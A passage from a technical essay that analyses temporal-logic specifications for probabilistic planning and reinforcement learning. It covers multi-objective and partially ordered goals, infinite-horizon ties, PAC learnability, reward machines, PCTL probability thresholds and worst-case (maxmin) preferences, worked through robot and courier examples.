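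With a single LTL formula, randomisation is never necessary, because a mixture's score is an average of its options' scores and cannot exceed the best of them. The same holds for a weighted sum of several probabilities. With equal weights, a₃ is best. Action a₁ is best only if goal 1 has more than five times the weight of goal 2. At exactly five times, a₁, a₃ and all their mixtures tie. A designer who strictly prefers the coin toss to both a₁ and a₃ therefore does not maximise any expected utility. This preference violates the independence axiom, as a single probability threshold does.

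Meeting several thresholds can also require memory. Suppose a robot can stay at station 1 or move for good to station 2, and the designer wants a positive probability that it stays at station 1 forever and a positive probability that it ends up at station 2. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to move eventually leaves station 1 with probability 1. It has to toss once, remember the result and stick to it. Etessami and colleagues use a similar example to show that randomness and memory may both be necessary.

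The algorithm combines the model with automata for all the formulas. For each set of formulas, it finds the states from which some policy satisfies all of them with probability 1, and treats reaching those states as a goal. A linear program can then solve the remaining problem of reaching several goals. Its variables are the expected numbers of times that the policy takes each action in each state, and the probability of reaching each goal is a linear function of these variables. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model.

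Listing all the best trade-offs, which form the Pareto curve, is harder. A pair of probabilities is on the curve if no other achievable pair matches it on one requirement and beats it on the other. Etessami and colleagues construct models in which the number of corners on the curve grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. A designer who accepts a small relative error can still compute an approximate curve in polynomial time.

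The curve for φ₁ and φ₂ omits the probability that both hold, so it shows the same point, (0.9, 0.9), whether or not the failures coincide. A designer who cares about the difference can add the formula "φ₁ and φ₂" as a third objective. The probabilities p₁, p₂ and j then determine the expected utility for any a and b.

### Goals in a partial order

A designer who sees every trade-off may still be unable to rank them. The vNM completeness axiom rules this out, but some planning researchers drop it and let users leave pairs of goals unranked, as in Wellman and Doyle's work on partial preferences.

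*Probabilistic Planning with Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Fu, 2021) attaches such preferences to the positions of an automaton. In its example, a robot visits regions A, B and C. Its supervisor wants it to visit as many as possible but, if it can visit only two, prefers A and B to any other pair. A preference for one set of outcomes over another has a value equal to the probability of the preferred set if that set is at least as probable as the other, and 0 otherwise. A planner then looks for the policy with the highest value within a time limit.

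This value can penalise an improvement. Suppose one policy visits the preferred pair, A and B, with probability 0.40, another pair with probability 0.35, and fewer than two regions otherwise. For the preference between pairs, it scores 0.40. A second policy visits A and B with probability 0.45 and another pair with probability 0.50. It scores 0, although it is more likely to visit the preferred pair and much more likely to visit two regions.

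Later work compares whole distributions instead. In Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, a gardener, Bob, has a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids on a limited battery. The best outcome is that it pollinates tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst is that it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Two outcomes fall in between, and Bob does not rank them against each other: pollinating two kinds with tulips not first ("two kinds"), and pollinating only tulips.

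Rahmani and colleagues compare policies by the probabilities of certain sets of outcomes. One policy is at least as good as another if it makes every set on a list at least as likely. They consider three lists, which can lead to different results. The probabilities below come from an abstract example of theirs with the same order of outcomes, applied here to Bob's garden:

| Set of outcomes | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
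|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.3 |
| Best or two kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best or only tulips | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Anything but the worst | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Under the strong order, which uses all four sets, neither policy is better. The weak order leaves out "anything but the worst", so the ambitious policy is better. The weak* order leaves out "best", so the cautious policy is better.

None of these orders asks Bob for utility numbers, but they still correspond to assumptions about utility. Let the best outcome have utility 1, the worst 0, "two kinds" a and "only tulips" b. The strong order ranks one policy above another only if every utility with a and b between 0 and 1 agrees that it is at least as good. If a + b is at most 1, the expected utility is

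(1 − a − b) × P(best) + a × P(best or two kinds) + b × P(best or only tulips)

None of the weights is negative, so the weak order gives the ranking on which all such utilities agree. The weak* order does the same for utilities with a + b of at least 1. These are the same two cases as for the blood sample and the form. Bob can therefore choose between the orders by deciding whether he prefers an even chance of the best and worst outcomes or an even chance of the two in between. If he can't decide, only the strong order is safe, and it leaves more policies unranked.

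To find a policy that no other policy beats, the planner treats the probability of each set on the list as a separate objective. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) proved in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* that, for the weak order, the unbeaten policies are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones in a suitable multi-objective model. There are usually many such policies, and Bob still has to pick one.

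Users also have to take care when a run can satisfy several goals. The 2024 method compares runs by the most preferred goals they satisfy. One run is at least as good as another if each of its most preferred goals is at least as good as some most preferred goal of the other run. If a user lists "visit A" and "visit B" as goals without ranking them, a run that visits only A is better than a run that visits both, because "visit B" is not at least as good as "visit A". The user can avoid this by listing "visit A and B" as a separate goal above the other two. Bob does not have this problem because his four outcomes exclude one another.

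Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, extend the approach to games against an opponent with reversed preferences. They give rank 0 to outcomes that no other outcome beats, remove these, give rank 1 to the unbeaten outcomes among the rest, and so on. In the garden, "two kinds" and "only tulips" would both have rank 1. These ranks are enough to find strategies with the best guaranteed outcome. If both players use such strategies, and both judge a strategy by its least preferred possible outcomes, neither gains by deviating. By that standard, Bob's cautious and ambitious policies are equally good because both can end in the worst outcome, even though the probability of this is 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other.

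## Requirements with no time limit

Suppose that one robot has a one in a million chance of hitting something at each step, and another has a one in a billion chance. If a step takes a second, the first robot runs for about 12 days on average before a collision and the second for about 32 years. The requirement is "never hit anything", with no time limit. A robot with collision probability h per step still satisfies it after n steps with probability (1 − h)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows, however small h is:

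| Steps | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 1 million | 0.368 | 0.999 |
| 1 billion | about 10^−434 | 0.368 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

Over infinite time, both robots violate the requirement with probability 1. An operator with a two-valued utility is therefore indifferent among these two robots and a third that drives straight into a wall.

Such ties occur in models that engineers build. *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control* (Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu, 2016) describes a simulated robot that moves at constant speed on a grid of 70 by 40 cells and must keep visiting certain regions without hitting a wall or an obstacle. Each attempt to turn fails with probability 0.2, and a robot that fails 35 times in a row has hit a boundary. The chance of 35 failures in a row is only about 3 × 10^−25, but the robot faces it repeatedly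 for ever. It therefore crashes with probability 1 under every policy, and all policies score 0.

Ties can also occur at probability 1. If one courier delivers a parcel with probability 0.5 each day until it succeeds, and another with probability 0.001, both satisfy "eventually delivered" with probability 1, although the second takes nearly three years on average.

If the robot can get from any state to any other, the best score for some requirements is always 0 or 1. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) study absolute liveness formulas in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. A trace that satisfies such a formula still satisfies it after any finite opening is added. "Eventually delivered" and "visit the ward infinitely often" are examples. If some policy satisfies the formula with positive probability, then the robot can satisfy it with probability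 1 in some part of the model. The best score is then 1, because the robot can go to that part first and the journey only adds a finite opening to the trace.

### Certain and almost certain

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The requirement "eventually heads" has probability 1, because the chance of n tails in a row is 1/2^n, which tends to 0 as n grows. An endless run of tails is still logically possible, though. A coin with heads on both sides satisfies the requirement in every possible outcome. Ehlers and colleagues call the first case almost-sure winning and the second sure winning.

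For someone who cares only about whether heads eventually comes up, the two coins have the same expected utility. They differ in this respect only on a set of traces with probability 0, which contributes nothing to the expected value of a bounded utility. That person would therefore pay nothing to switch to the two-headed coin.

Preferring one of the two coins because the other can fail conflicts with the first premise of the argument for the satisfaction probability, which is that options are judged by their trace probabilities. Suppose a machine first draws a whole number n with probability 1/2^n and then shows n − 1 tails followed by a head. It is certain to show heads, yet it gives every sequence the same probability as the fair coin does. Anyone who prefers the machine to the fair coin is therefore not judging them by their trace probabilities.

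There is a better reason to prefer certainty, which is that the model may be wrong. Suppose that the coin wears out, so that toss n lands heads with probability 1/(n + 1)². The first toss then has a chance of 1/4, the second 1/9 and the third 1/16. The probability that heads never comes up is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

An engineer who measured a 1/4 chance of heads on the first toss and assumed it stayed constant would calculate a probability of 1 for "eventually heads", the same as for the two-headed coin. If the engineer includes the wear in the model, the probability falls to 0.5 while the two-headed coin's stays at 1, so the satisfaction probability ranks the two-headed coin higher.

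### Scores that break the tie

The simplest way to separate the two robots is to set a time limit. Over a million steps they score 0.368 and 0.999. The choice of limit can also change which of two robots scores higher. Suppose a third robot has a 0.01 chance of a collision at startup and a one in a billion chance at every later step. It scores lower than the robot with the constant one in a million chance if the limit is less than about 10,000 steps, or just under three hours, and higher if the limit is longer.

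The mean time to failure needs no time limit. It is the expected utility when a run's utility is the number of steps before the first collision. This utility has no upper bound, so a robot that crashes on its first step with probability 0.99 and otherwise never crashes has an infinite mean time to failure. It therefore ranks above a robot that is certain to run for a billion steps before crashing, and few operators would agree with that ranking.

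*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) keeps the form of LTL but gives each temporal operator a random time window. Each window stays open with probability μ at each step, so its length is geometrically distributed. An "always" formula holds if its window closes before a violation, and an "eventually" formula fails if its window closes before a success.

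Let x be the score of a robot with collision probability h under "always not hit". The window closes with probability 1 − μ, which counts as success. Otherwise the robot has to get through the step and then faces the same situation again, so

x = (1 − μ) + μ × (1 − h) × x

and therefore

x = (1 − μ) / (1 − μ + μh)

If the window lasts a million steps on average, the robot with the one in a million chance scores 0.5 and the other 0.999.

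These scores depend on the length of the window, so the designer has to choose it carefully. With an average window of 1,000 steps, a robot that is certain to crash at step 10,000 scores about 0.99995, because the window has almost always closed by then. A robot that crashes at the start with probability 0.0001 and never afterwards scores 0.9999. The second robot is far better for a designer who wants it never to crash.

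Ehlers and colleagues propose a criterion for tasks that recur, such as a patrol. A policy marks some moments as goals, for example each arrival at the next room. Its score is the largest p such that, from the start and after every goal, the robot reaches the next goal with probability at least p. If each leg of the patrol takes 100 steps, the robots with collision probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion per step score about 0.9999 and 0.9999999. A robot with score p completes at least p/(1 − p) legs on average before it fails, which is about ten thousand for the first robot and ten million for the second. The criterion sets no limit on the time between goals, so the robot can take a slow route to avoid a risk. Ehlers and colleagues see this as an advantage over time limits, which would force a trade-off between safety and the length of the patrol.

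However, this score is not an expected utility, because it depends on the worst leg. Suppose that policies X, Y and Z patrol different corridors and reach each next goal with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively, so X is better than Y. If a coin toss decides between X and Z, the robot may end up in Z's corridor, so the mixture scores 0.8. The mixture of Y and Z also scores 0.8. The strict preference for X over Y becomes a tie when each is mixed with Z, which violates the independence axiom.

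### Continuity in mixtures, traces and models

"Continuity" has several easily confused meanings in this subject. The vNM continuity axiom concerns mixtures, and a two-valued utility for "never hit" satisfies it even without a time limit.

Continuity in traces concerns the outcomes themselves, and two traces are close if they share a long opening. Traces with later and later collisions converge to the safe trace, but each of them has utility 0 and the safe trace has utility 1, so utility is not continuous in traces.

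A theorem that assumes weak continuity cannot cover "always safe". Weak continuity requires that if every lottery in a convergent sequence is no better than some lottery M, then the limit is no better than M. Let M be a collision at step 1 with probability 1. For every n, a collision at step n with probability 1 is as good as M, since all violations have the same utility. But as n grows, these lotteries converge to safety with probability 1, which is better than M. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* uses an axiom of this kind. Fishburn's dominance axiom avoids the problem because it does not involve limits of traces.

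It can be reasonable to require weak continuity, which in effect means that a collision far enough in the future must be nearly as good as no collision. Someone who accepts this should give up the two-valued utility for "never hit" and could instead use the random windows of Littman and colleagues. With those windows, a collision that is sure to happen at step n scores 1 minus a power of μ, and this score approaches 1 as n grows.

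A pass/fail utility is continuous in traces only if the same fixed number of steps is enough to decide every trace. "Delivered within 30 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually delivered" does not. The condition is necessary because, if no fixed number were enough, there would be undecided prefixes of every length. Since each step has only finitely many possible labels, some infinite trace would then have only undecided prefixes. The utility would be discontinuous at that trace, because traces that match it for arbitrarily many steps could have the opposite result.

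The score can also be discontinuous in the model's parameters. In an example from Littman and colleagues, an agent must stay in a good state forever and chooses between two actions, each with its own probability of keeping it there at each step. An action scores 1 if that probability is exactly 1, but 0 if it is 1 − 10^−12. With a time limit of a thousand steps, the same change in the model would lower the score by about a billionth.

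The score of a memoryless policy changes continuously with the transition probabilities as long as the set of possible transitions stays fixed. It can jump when a transition that had probability 0 becomes possible. Observation cannot rule out such a transition, which matters when the model is learned from data.

### Learning from a limited number of trials

A reinforcement learner does not know the model's probabilities and has to estimate them by trying actions. For ordinary discounted rewards, there are probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithms. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a policy whose score is within ε of the best. The number of trials this takes depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

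Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL objective has a PAC algorithm if and only if its formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of every trace determine whether it satisfies the formula. The result holds even for algorithms that can try any action in any state, so the difficulty does not come from exploration.

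Their example has two models that look alike. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, and each action leaves it there with probability 1 − p. In one model, the left action leads to the goal with probability p and the right action leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other model, the actions are the other way round. The requirement is "eventually reach the goal". Repeating the correct action scores 1 and repeating the other scores 0. Until the agent has seen at least one move, it can only guess. The chance of seeing one in N trials is at most

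1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million trials and p equal to one in a billion, this is 0.001. More trials help for that p, but for any fixed number of trials there is a smaller p for which they are useless. The requirement "never reach the dead end" has the same problem in the same two models.

A time limit removes the difficulty because errors can accumulate over only a fixed number of steps. If, for every state and action, the estimated probability of any set of next states is off by at most e, then the estimated probability of any event in the first H steps is off by at most H × e. With a limit of 30 steps, estimating the next-state probabilities to within 0.001 keeps the error within 0.03. Without a time limit, H is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

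Later work weakens the guarantee or the requirement. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) change the objective and prove that any score that is continuous in traces has a PAC algorithm. For any tolerance, one can find a length beyond which the rest of the trace changes the score by no more than that tolerance, cut the task off there and use an existing method for fixed-length tasks. The result covers the random windows of Littman and colleagues and discounted rewards that depend on an automaton's state. Continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary.

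Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, keep the requirement but assume more information about the environment. They define a recurrence time T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps has settled into a set of states it will never leave and has visited each of them at least twice. The run's finite behaviour by then shows what it will do for ever. Given T, their algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the model.

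The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It treats any action with too few trials as certain to satisfy the requirement, which leads it to explore those actions. It then computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for T steps and updates the counts. When the policy can no longer reach an undertested action within T steps, the algorithm stops and returns that policy. With high probability, the policy's score is within 6ε of the best.

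Someone who does not know T can bound it from the number of states |S| and the smallest positive transition probability p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| × log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

For ε = 0.05 and p_min = 0.1, the bound is about 22,000 steps for a model with three states and about 700 billion for one with ten. This is the worst case, and real recurrence times may be far shorter. The user still has to supply some information about the rarest events before learning starts. For the robots at the beginning of this section, that would mean stating that every collision probability is either zero or at least one in a billion.

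Another possibility is to drop the limit on the number of trials. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, give an algorithm that works in rounds. It uses a translation of LTL objectives into average rewards, and in round k it solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. But the user cannot tell when that round has come, so the result gives no confidence in any particular policy.

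Learning is even harder in practice. Shao writes that existing methods with optimality guarantees need far too many samples, and that it is unclear how to choose the settings those guarantees depend on.

### Rewards for single events

Most learning algorithms use rewards, numbers that the agent collects step by step. If the vNM axioms hold, a reward always exists, because one can define the reward of each event as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, so it need not be a Markov reward, which depends only on the current event.

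Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly when a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences among lotteries over finite histories. Besides the four vNM axioms, the preferences have to satisfy temporal γ-indifference. Let t be an event, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and A follows. For each event there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

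u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

So an event in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but always by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two mixtures. If γ(t) is 1, for example, the person is indifferent between a fair coin toss between t·A and B and a fair coin toss between t·B and A. The theorem says that all five axioms hold if and only if the utility of a history follows the rule

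u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r is a Markov reward and the empty history has utility 0.

"Never hit" and "eventually delivered" both satisfy the axiom:

| Requirement | Event | r | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hit | Collision | −1 | 0 |
| Never hit | Anything else | 0 | 1 |
| Eventually delivered | Delivery | 1 | 0 |
| Eventually delivered | Anything else | 0 | 1 |

A collision is a terminal event for "never hit", so its γ is 0. After any other event, whether the requirement is satisfied depends on the rest of the history, so γ is 1. The utility is 0 for a history without a collision and −1 for one with a collision.

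The requirement "collect, and later deliver" does not satisfy the axiom. A history consisting of a delivery and one consisting of a quiet step both violate the requirement, because neither contains a collection, so they have the same utility. If a collection is added to the front of each, "collect, deliver" satisfies the requirement and "collect, quiet step" does not, so their utilities differ by 1. The axiom would require this difference to equal γ times the original difference of 0, which is impossible for any γ.

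The delivery robot's formula, G(not hit) and F(delivered), fails for a similar reason. A quiet step alone and a collision alone both violate it, because neither contains a delivery. After a delivery, however, a quiet step satisfies the formula and a collision violates it. The operator can avoid this by writing "not hit until delivered", which ignores everything after the delivery. Then a collision has reward 0, a delivery has reward 1, both have γ = 0, and the axiom holds.

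Adding an automaton's current state to each event fixes the failures. For example, if each event also records whether the robot has already collected the parcel, "delivery after a collection" becomes a separate event with reward 1 and γ = 0. All other events have reward 0 and γ = 1. The reward again depends only on the current event. The product construction has the same effect.

The factor γ has to vary between events, and an example from Littman and colleagues shows what goes wrong with a single discount factor. One action is certain to reach the goal but passes through a bad state on the way. The other has probability 1 − p of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, and otherwise gets stuck in one forever. The first action satisfies the requirement "avoid bad states until the goal" with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p, so the second is better for every p below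 1. Suppose the designer uses a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty for each step in a bad state. Any penalty above 0.16 then makes the second action better when p is 0.1, but no penalty does when p is 0.3.

This happens because a stuck agent receives the penalty at every step, and with a discount factor of 0.8 these penalties add up to five times a single one. Once p exceeds 0.2, the expected penalty from the risk of getting stuck is greater than the penalty for one certain pass through a bad state, however large the single penalty is. If γ = 0 in the bad state, nothing after the first visit counts, so the problem does not arise.

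The theorem of Bowling and colleagues covers only finite histories, so they need a further rule to compare policies that run for ever. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, for every length from some point onwards, its lottery over histories of that length is at least as good. Under this rule, the robot with the one in a billion chance of a collision is better because it is ahead at every length, although both robots' satisfaction probabilities tend to 0. By the same rule, the courier who delivers with probability 0.5 a day is better.

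However, the rule leaves some policies unranked. Suppose one robot crosses a dangerous road on odd days and another on even days. Each crossing causes a collision with probability 0.75, except the first robot's first crossing, which causes one with probability 0.5. After one day, the robots' chances of having avoided a collision are 0.5 and 1. After two days they are 0.5 and 0.25, and after three days 0.125 and 0.25. The lead changes every day, forever, so under the rule neither robot is at least as good as the other. Abel and Ho (2026) restate the theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* and call the rule a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but "just one choice".

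Finite histories are also a poor fit for requirements such as "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a reply". Any finite history can be continued so that the requirement holds or so that it fails. One could check whether a request is outstanding at the end of the history, but the result may change with every new request.

### Average rewards

For recurring tasks, a natural alternative is the long-run average reward per step. It needs no discount factor, and the rewards in any finite initial period don't affect it. Le and colleagues study whether one can always choose rewards so that a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability.

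This is impossible with Markov rewards. In one example, a car may stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and the requirement is to visit the station exactly once. A successful car visits once and then stays put for ever, so its average reward is the reward for staying put. A car that never visits the station gets the same average but violates the requirement.

A reward machine solves the problem. It has finitely many internal states, which let the reward depend on the past. Here the states record whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. The reward is 1 at each step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise. A car that visits exactly once gets a long-run average reward of 1, and every other car gets 0.

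Le and colleagues prove that such a machine exists for every LTL formula, and that the designer can build it without knowing the model's probabilities. The machine gives a reward of 1 while the run is in an accepting end component, a part of the model where the agent can satisfy the requirement for ever. It also prescribes one action for each state of the component and stops the reward if the agent takes a different one. Without this rule, an agent could collect the reward by staying in the component without satisfying the requirement. Suppose that an agent can move freely between two rooms and has to visit the second infinitely often. Both rooms belong to the accepting component, so the agent would collect the full reward even if it stayed in the first room for ever. Since the agent discovers the model as it goes, the machine also records every transition seen so far and revises its prescriptions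 when a new one appears.

With this machine, a policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability. For every policy, there is also another whose average reward is at least the first one's satisfaction probability. So if learning finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, that policy's satisfaction probability is also within ε of the best. The drawback is that the machine has exponentially many states, because it remembers sets of transitions.

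Kazemi and colleagues, in a paper whose journal version appeared in March 2026, study an agent that learns in one unbroken run. Most methods repeatedly return the agent to its starting point during training, which is impossible for systems such as a plant that cannot stop. For learning in a single run, standard average-reward algorithms need a model in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Adding an automaton or a reward machine can destroy this property. In the petrol example, the count can never go back from two to one, so a single mistake would spoil all further learning. Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that preserve the property for absolute liveness formulas, and prove that their method converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments, it found optimal policies in a single run where earlier methods failed.

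"Never hit" is not an absolute liveness formula, because adding a collision to the start of a safe trace makes the trace violate it. The method does apply to "eventually, never hit again", but this requirement is much weaker, since a robot can satisfy it after a thousand collisions as long as no more follow.

The method can also choose, among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, the one with the highest average of some other reward, such as output or saved energy. This can break a tie between policies that all have probability 1, but it can also exploit the missing time limit. Suppose a hospital robot has to visit a ward infinitely often and saves energy on every day it stays in its charging bay. It could visit on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is 11 visits in the first 1,024 days and one in the next 1,024. The robot is certain to satisfy the requirement, and its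 average saving approaches that of a robot that never leaves the bay.

An operator who wants a visit every day has to write that into the formula. But if each visit can fail with some constant probability, however small, "a visit every day forever" is satisfied with probability 0, and all robots tie again. A requirement such as "at least 95 visits in the next 100 days" avoids both problems.

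## Probability thresholds and worst-case probabilities

In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the formula P≥0.99[F delivered] is true of a robot exactly when it eventually delivers with probability at least 0.99. Engineers often state their aims in this form. *SymAware* (Casablanca, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the task of designing a controller that satisfies an LTL formula with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is the largest acceptable risk.

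If the threshold is treated as a preference, all passing policies are equally good and all failing policies are equally bad. This violates the independence axiom. A policy with satisfaction probability 0.995 passes and one with 0.98 fails, so the operator prefers the first. If a fair coin decides between each of these policies and a third with satisfaction probability 0.5, the resulting mixtures have satisfaction probabilities 0.7475 and 0.74. Both fail, so the operator is indifferent between them. No utility over traces can represent these preferences.

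Treating all policies that meet the threshold as equal can also lead to deliberate failures. Suppose a robot can either deliver its parcel with certainty or save its battery by staying in its bay. If it minimises energy use subject to a 99 per cent threshold, it stays in the bay on a randomly chosen 1 per cent of days. The designer probably meant the 1 per cent as an allowance for accidents.

### Thresholds as acceptance rules

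A threshold makes more sense as a rule for accepting or rejecting a policy. Suppose the operator can hire a courier instead of using the robot and, in a standard gamble, judges the courier to be as good as a policy with satisfaction probability 0.99. An operator who maximises expected utility then uses the robot if its satisfaction probability is above this threshold and hires the courier if it is below.

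An offer of a policy with probability p is therefore worth the larger of p and 0.99. Offers of 0.98 and 0.5 are worth the same because the operator would decline both. The two mixtures tie for the same reason if the operator has to accept or decline before the coin toss, since the courier is better than either. If the operator can decide after the toss, the mixture containing 0.995 is worth (0.995 + 0.99)/2 = 0.9925 and the other is worth 0.99, so the original preference still holds.

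Regulators use thresholds in a similar way to decide which designs may operate, and manufacturers and customers choose among those. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the highest requires less than one per 100 million hours. Guidance on certifying large aircraft limits the probability per flight hour to about one in a billion for a catastrophic failure condition, one in ten million for a hazardous one, and one in 100,000 for a major one.

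Limits that depend on the severity of harm avoid one fault of the pass/fail score. If the delivery robot's operator allows a probability of 0.1 for a scrape and 0.001 for an injury, the short route passes and the long route fails, although the long route has the higher satisfaction probability. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that society could set such limits for AI systems. They call the yearly frequencies of harmful events of different sizes a "societal risk curve".

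A limit is only useful if someone can check it, and testing alone can't confirm the aviation limit, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence is fairly weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test with probability 0.37. The test would have to cover about three million miles to reduce this probability to 0.05. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the inference may fail if, for example, people start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars.

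Engineers can get lower failure rates by combining components. If two sensors each fail about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. But if one failure in a hundred also disables the other sensor, that chance is about 300 times higher. The calculated probability then depends mostly on the assumption of independence.

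### Probabilities inside a formula

PCTL also allows one threshold inside another. The formula P≥0.99[G P≥0.9[F charged]] requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot always remains in states from which it would reach a charger with probability at least 0.9. The inner part depends on what could happen from a state, which a trace of actual events doesn't record.

Suppose that a robot travels from its bay to a door in one step, and that a coin toss determines whether it then delivers the parcel or gets stuck. One policy tosses the coin in the bay and remembers the result, and another tosses it at the door. If the labels do not record the toss, every trace has the same probability under both policies. Now consider the requirement

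P≥0.5[X P≥0.9[X delivered]]

where X means "next". With probability at least 0.5, the robot must next be in a state from which it delivers at the following step with probability at least 0.9. If the robot tossed the coin in the bay, half of its runs reach the door already certain to deliver, so the requirement holds. If it tosses the coin at the door, the probability of delivery there is always 0.5, so the requirement fails.

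Every utility over traces gives both policies the same expected value, so none can reproduce the formula.

A model checker evaluates such a formula from the inside out. It finds the states that satisfy the inner part, gives them a new label and then treats the label as a basic fact. The label depends on what the policy would do next, so the same trace can receive different labels under different policies. The inner threshold is therefore not an ordinary property of traces.

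The timing of the toss matters if someone at the door could take the parcel from a robot that is bound to get stuck. But the operator can then add this help to the model, which changes the traces.

Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, put thresholds on conditions at single moments. A condition such as "on the safe side of the wall" is true at a given time if its probability is at least 1 − η. They assume that the engineer knows the mean and covariance of the random disturbances but not their exact distribution, and they require the condition to hold for every distribution that fits. If the distance to the wall has mean m and standard deviation σ, this becomes

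m ≥ σ × √((1 − η)/η)

For η = 0.05, the robot's average distance from the wall must be at least 4.4 standard deviations. If the engineer knew the distribution was normal, 1.6 would be enough.

The temporal operators then apply to these conditions, so whether the formula holds depends on a changing distribution instead of single traces. "Always on the safe side" can therefore hold even when the robot has a 5 per cent chance of being on the wrong side at each of 100 moments. If these errors are independent, the robot stays on the safe side at all 100 moments with probability only 0.006.

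### Minimum probabilities

When the environment makes some of the choices in a Markov decision process, a PCTL formula with a lower threshold holds only if every way of making those choices meets the threshold. The model checker therefore computes the minimum satisfaction probability. The same calculation applies when the designer has several candidate models and doesn't know which is right.

Suppose that builders are working in one of two corridors, and a robot has to choose its route without knowing which. Policy A takes the north corridor and policy B takes the south one:

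| Policy | Builders in the south | Builders in the north | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An operator who ranks policies by their worst case is indifferent between A and B. Mixing A evenly with B gives the coin toss, whose worst case is 0.5, and mixing B with itself gives B, whose worst case is 0.1. Independence requires the operator to be indifferent between the coin toss and B, but the operator prefers the coin toss.

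Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. If satisfying traces have utility 1 and violating traces have utility 0, the lowest expected utility is the minimum satisfaction probability.

Their weaker version of independence, called certainty independence, applies only when the third option has the same expected utility under every distribution. For example, suppose two policies have worst-case probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and each is mixed evenly with a policy that has probability 0.6 in every model. The worst cases become 0.45 and 0.40, so the ranking doesn't change. Another axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. This allows the coin toss to be better than both A and B.

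A Bayesian operator would instead assign a probability w to the builders being in the south. Policy A then scores 0.1 + 0.8w, B scores 0.9 − 0.8w and the coin toss scores 0.5. The toss never scores higher than both A and B, and all three tie at w = 0.5. The worst-case operator chooses as if w were 0.5, but this implied probability depends on which policies are available. Suppose a third policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.8 if the builders are in the south and 0.3 if they are in the north. The best mixture then uses the third policy with probability 0.62 and B otherwise, which gives a worst case of 0.53. The implied w falls to 0.46, although the operator has learned nothing new about where the builders are.

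The coin toss helps only if the environment cannot react to its result. Suppose that instead of builders, a prankster watches the robot leave and then blocks the corridor it has chosen. The robot now succeeds with probability 0.1 whichever way the coin lands, so its overall probability of success is also 0.1.

An environment can also react during a run. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the requirement is that two tosses give different results. If the bias is the same for both tosses, the probability of meeting the requirement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for either value. If the environment can choose the bias again in response to the first toss, the worst choice makes the same result likely, and the probability falls to 0.10. The minimum depends on which case applies, so the designer has to decide that first.

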